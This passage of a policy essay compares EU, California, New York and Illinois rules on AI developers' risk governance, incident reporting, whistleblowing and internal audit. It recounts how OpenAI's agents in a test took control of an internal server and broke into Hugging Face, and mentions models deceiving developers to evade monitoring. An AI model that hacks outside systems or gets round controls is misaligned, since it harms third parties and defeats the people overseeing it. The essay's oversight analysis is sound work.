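| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with that work and check it, including by assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a CRO, who does not run research or products |
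| Assurance | Tell the board whether the company's risk processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Under the code, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if it follows these suggestions as far as they suit its risks. A company can choose another arrangement but then has to defend it.

Under this scheme, incident response belongs to the executives who run research or products. They know the work best and can stop it without asking anyone, but they are also the most likely to want it to continue. The monitoring executive is supposed to challenge them, but the code doesn't give this person the right to overrule them or report directly to the board. American banking rules, by contrast, require a large bank's CRO to report to both the chief executive and a board committee. The four responsibilities also don't mention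 a CISO, so each company has to decide whether its CISO owns part of the risk or monitors it.

The code also requires top management to ensure that the people with these responsibilities get "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team can't test a model without computing power, but the word "appropriate" leaves the amount open to wide interpretation.

Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of signs of this include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers who act on internal reports. Such a survey would cost little and could reveal the kind of fear that outside reviewers found at Boeing more than four years after its reorganisation.

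OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to both companies. The obligations began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to fix problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person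 team* (Stan, 2026), so the office will probably have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical incidents, the risks of using models internally, and "internal governance practices to ensure implementation".

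The law doesn't specify what those practices should be, but the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company fails to follow its own framework. A company that publishes a precise rule, such as requiring its head of safety to brief the board every month, therefore takes on a much greater legal duty than one that describes its governance vaguely. The penalty is small by European standards. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

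SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who work on critical safety risks report a serious danger or a breach of the law anonymously, and to give those who report monthly updates on the company's response. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone the report accuses. Anthropic's own channel is faster for the most serious cases, since its board must be told promptly of a substantiated report about a material safety risk.

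These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a live internet connection in a sealed test might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still help. The protections apply to disclosures made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power over the problem, but not to a journalist.

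If a covered employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is a stronger deterrent than a promise not to retaliate, because companies can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As in California, large developers must describe their internal governance, but the law does not dictate it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no section on whistleblowers, so it lacks the guaranteed route to directors that California's law gives them.

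New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, could eventually require more, because the law gives it broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new research centre will help the department's AI office review companies' frameworks. The state attorney general has also set up an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the federal government opposes such state laws and may challenge them in court.

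Illinois comes closest to examining a company's structure. From 2028, its law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the law's requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that auditors will ask whether these people have enough authority and resources. An auditor could presumably criticise an arrangement in which the safety chief has to ask the head of research for computing time. The company doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

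### One incident under four sets of rules

These rules can treat the same event very differently, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Suppose they had all been in force in July 2026, and that their deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the company's agents had stored.

| Rules | What the company must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
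| New York and Illinois | A critical safety incident, once there is a reasonable belief that it occurred | 23 July |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach to which a model led | 25 July |
| California | A critical safety incident, once discovered | 4 August |

The European question is fairly easy to answer. Security staff had the credentials and logs, and could tell within hours that OpenAI's models had broken into another company. Lawyers might argue about whether the duty covers a model that isn't on the market, but the code refers to a model's entire life.

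The American question is much harder because the three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. No such harm has been reported at Hugging Face. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

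No single team at OpenAI could have answered all of that:

- Alignment researchers would have to judge whether the agents had deceived anyone.
- Security staff would know which controls the agents had got around.
- The people who ran ExploitGym would know what behaviour the test was meant to provoke. It was meant to provoke hacking, which isn't necessarily the same as deceiving OpenAI.
- Specialists in catastrophic risk would have to decide whether the danger had materially increased, and lawyers would apply the definition.

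If any one of these groups could block a report by answering no, OpenAI might never have filed one, despite the break-in. California's law was already in force that July, so OpenAI had to decide whether the law required a report. The public can't easily learn what it decided, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Seventy-two hours is also very little time for this kind of judgement. Anthropic took almost six weeks after its first account of its own test incidents to conclude that its models had been misaligned. New York and Illinois partly allow for this by requiring only a reasonable belief and accepting amended reports. In both states the 72 hours can start when the company learns the facts, so managers can't gain time by delaying the meeting where they classify the incident. A company therefore needs one person who can file a provisional report without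 waiting for every team to agree. DWT advises companies to have procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident before the deadline.

The reporting period might also have started earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that something had taken administrator control of an internal server, and they cancelled the agents' credentials. If OpenAI had classed this as a serious breach caused by its own models, the European code would have required a report by 10 July. The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

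A report to the AI Office would probably not have prompted European officials to act overnight, but it had to include the chain of events. Someone at OpenAI would therefore have had to find out how the agents got control, and might have come across the closed alert from 27 June. The code warns that information about what led to an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company knows it has had one, so signatories commit to keeping track of such information before anything serious happens.

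Under the code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

All of these reports go to the authorities. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, 高 reported. OpenAI published that post on 21 July, four days before a report would have been due if the reporting period had started on 20 July. A developer could meet the European deadline without telling the public, and these reporting rules don't require it to tell the company its model attacked.

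### Internal audit for AI developers

The European code's four responsibilities closely resemble the three lines model with a board above it. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, had already applied that model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Schuett argued that it could help companies find risks that nobody was covering, improve weak practices and give directors a better view of what managers were doing. Anthropic had a gap of the first kind, since none of its existing checks had covered its tests with outside firms.

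Schuett made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that their risks are hard to assess, and that developers did not seem to be following established practice in managing them. Internal auditors who report to the board could identify ineffective practices and tell directors about them. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, so that staff have a contact who doesn't work for the managers they are complaining about.

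For example, an auditor might check a random sample of 50 security alerts that staff had closed. If 5 percent of closures were wrong, the sample would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only one in a thousand were wrong, the chance would be about 5 percent. Such audits are therefore better at finding recurring problems than a single dangerous event. An audit at OpenAI might have revealed that responders could dismiss alerts about agents without consulting an alignment researcher, but it would have been unlikely to pick out the alert of 27 June in time.

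For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts and received 51 replies from people at AI labs, universities and civil society groups. Of the respondents, 86 percent agreed that labs should have an internal audit team. This suggests the proposal was uncontroversial among respondents, but it is weak evidence that internal audit would make AI safer, because they were giving opinions about something few AI developers had tried.

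Gomez and colleagues proposed a more detailed design for the audit team in December 2025, covering its mandate, reporting line, access and staffing. The older cases suggest that weakness in any one of these could make the others nearly useless. NASA's safety chief had a reporting line but too few staff, and Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met often but lacked information. The mandate matters just as much, because auditors allowed to examine only released models would miss internal tests, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

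### Objections to internal audit

Much of an auditor's work doesn't require a deep understanding of AI models. An auditor can find out whether anyone had switched on the monitors during a test, or who approved a restart, without understanding the model's reasoning. The objection that auditors don't understand models well enough to judge them therefore applies to only part of the work, though Schuett acknowledged that the benefits of auditing depend on auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice.

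Deeper questions need specialists, but Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that Illinois requires of outside auditors. A developer could lend its own researchers to the audit team, but the IIA's rules would bar them from auditing work they had recently done. At a small lab, this might exclude most of the people who understand the work.

Audits also take up the time of the people being audited, who are often safety and security staff with little to spare. That time is easier to justify if auditors focus on a few decisions that could do great harm, such as whether to restart a test after an escape. Checking every form would take much longer and probably find less.

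Secrecy matters more for AI developers than for most companies. Every additional person who can read about a model's weaknesses could leak them, and a written audit report could end up in a lawsuit. Internal auditors have an advantage on secrecy because they are already employees and rarely need the model weights. Illinois lets developers restrict outside auditors' note-taking and make them read documents on the premises. Such limits are reasonable for the most sensitive files, but a company could also use them to make a thorough audit very slow.

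The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can make directors feel safe without making the company safer. Equifax's auditors had warned about unpatched systems before the theft but nobody followed up, so better auditors wouldn't have solved the problem. A board could reduce this danger by keeping a list of unresolved findings, with a deadline and a responsible executive for each, and asking about the overdue ones at every meeting. Schuett also acknowledged that senior managers may still influence what the auditors examine.

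### Which roles the developers have filled

Oversight is the role that developers have filled most visibly. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind relies on councils. The European code allows this if the councils are suitably independent, but Google DeepMind's own executives have led two of them.

An equivalent of a bank's chief risk officer is harder to find. The European code would keep this person out of research management, but OpenAI's Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's last publicly known responsible scaling officer, was also its chief science officer.

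Neither company is necessarily breaking the code, since each could have given the monitoring role to another executive or have a good argument for a different arrangement. But OpenAI merged safety into research in July 2026, a year after the code's drafters had recommended keeping a senior monitor outside research. If the AI Office asks OpenAI to justify that choice, the answer could reveal more about how the merged structure works than the company has published.

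Internal audit is the least visible of the four roles. Some developers may have internal auditors who test their AI safety work, but none features them prominently in its public safety policy. Anthropic has colleagues look for weaknesses in a draft risk report, which usefully tests the evidence. An auditor would ask different questions, such as whether the company followed its own procedure and whether those colleagues saw everything they needed. METR and the other outside groups now working inside the labs do some of this, but they need the companies' permission and don't answer to the companies' boards.

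### Evaluators inside the labs

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would rely less on these internal roles. It would put outside evaluators inside the labs that build the most capable models, require risk assessments, and give the government power to block risky training.

With a legal right of access in place, companies could no longer remove evaluators at will, as Anthropic and OpenAI can now. The right would also separate the job of finding a danger from the job of stopping it. Evaluators wouldn't need to persuade the head of research if they could take their findings to an official with the power to act.

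Evaluators would still depend on the developer for much of their information, and working beside its staff every day could make them reluctant to criticise it. A public body or a fund that developers don't control should probably pay them, so that developers can't put pressure on them as Boeing could on its staff who acted for the FAA.

Government supervisors can also be slow, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank. An AI model can do damage in days, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so evaluators would need a way to pause work while officials decide. They would need to see security alerts as well as safety tests. An evaluator who sat only with OpenAI's safety researchers would probably not have heard about the alert of 27 June 2026, because security responders closed it.
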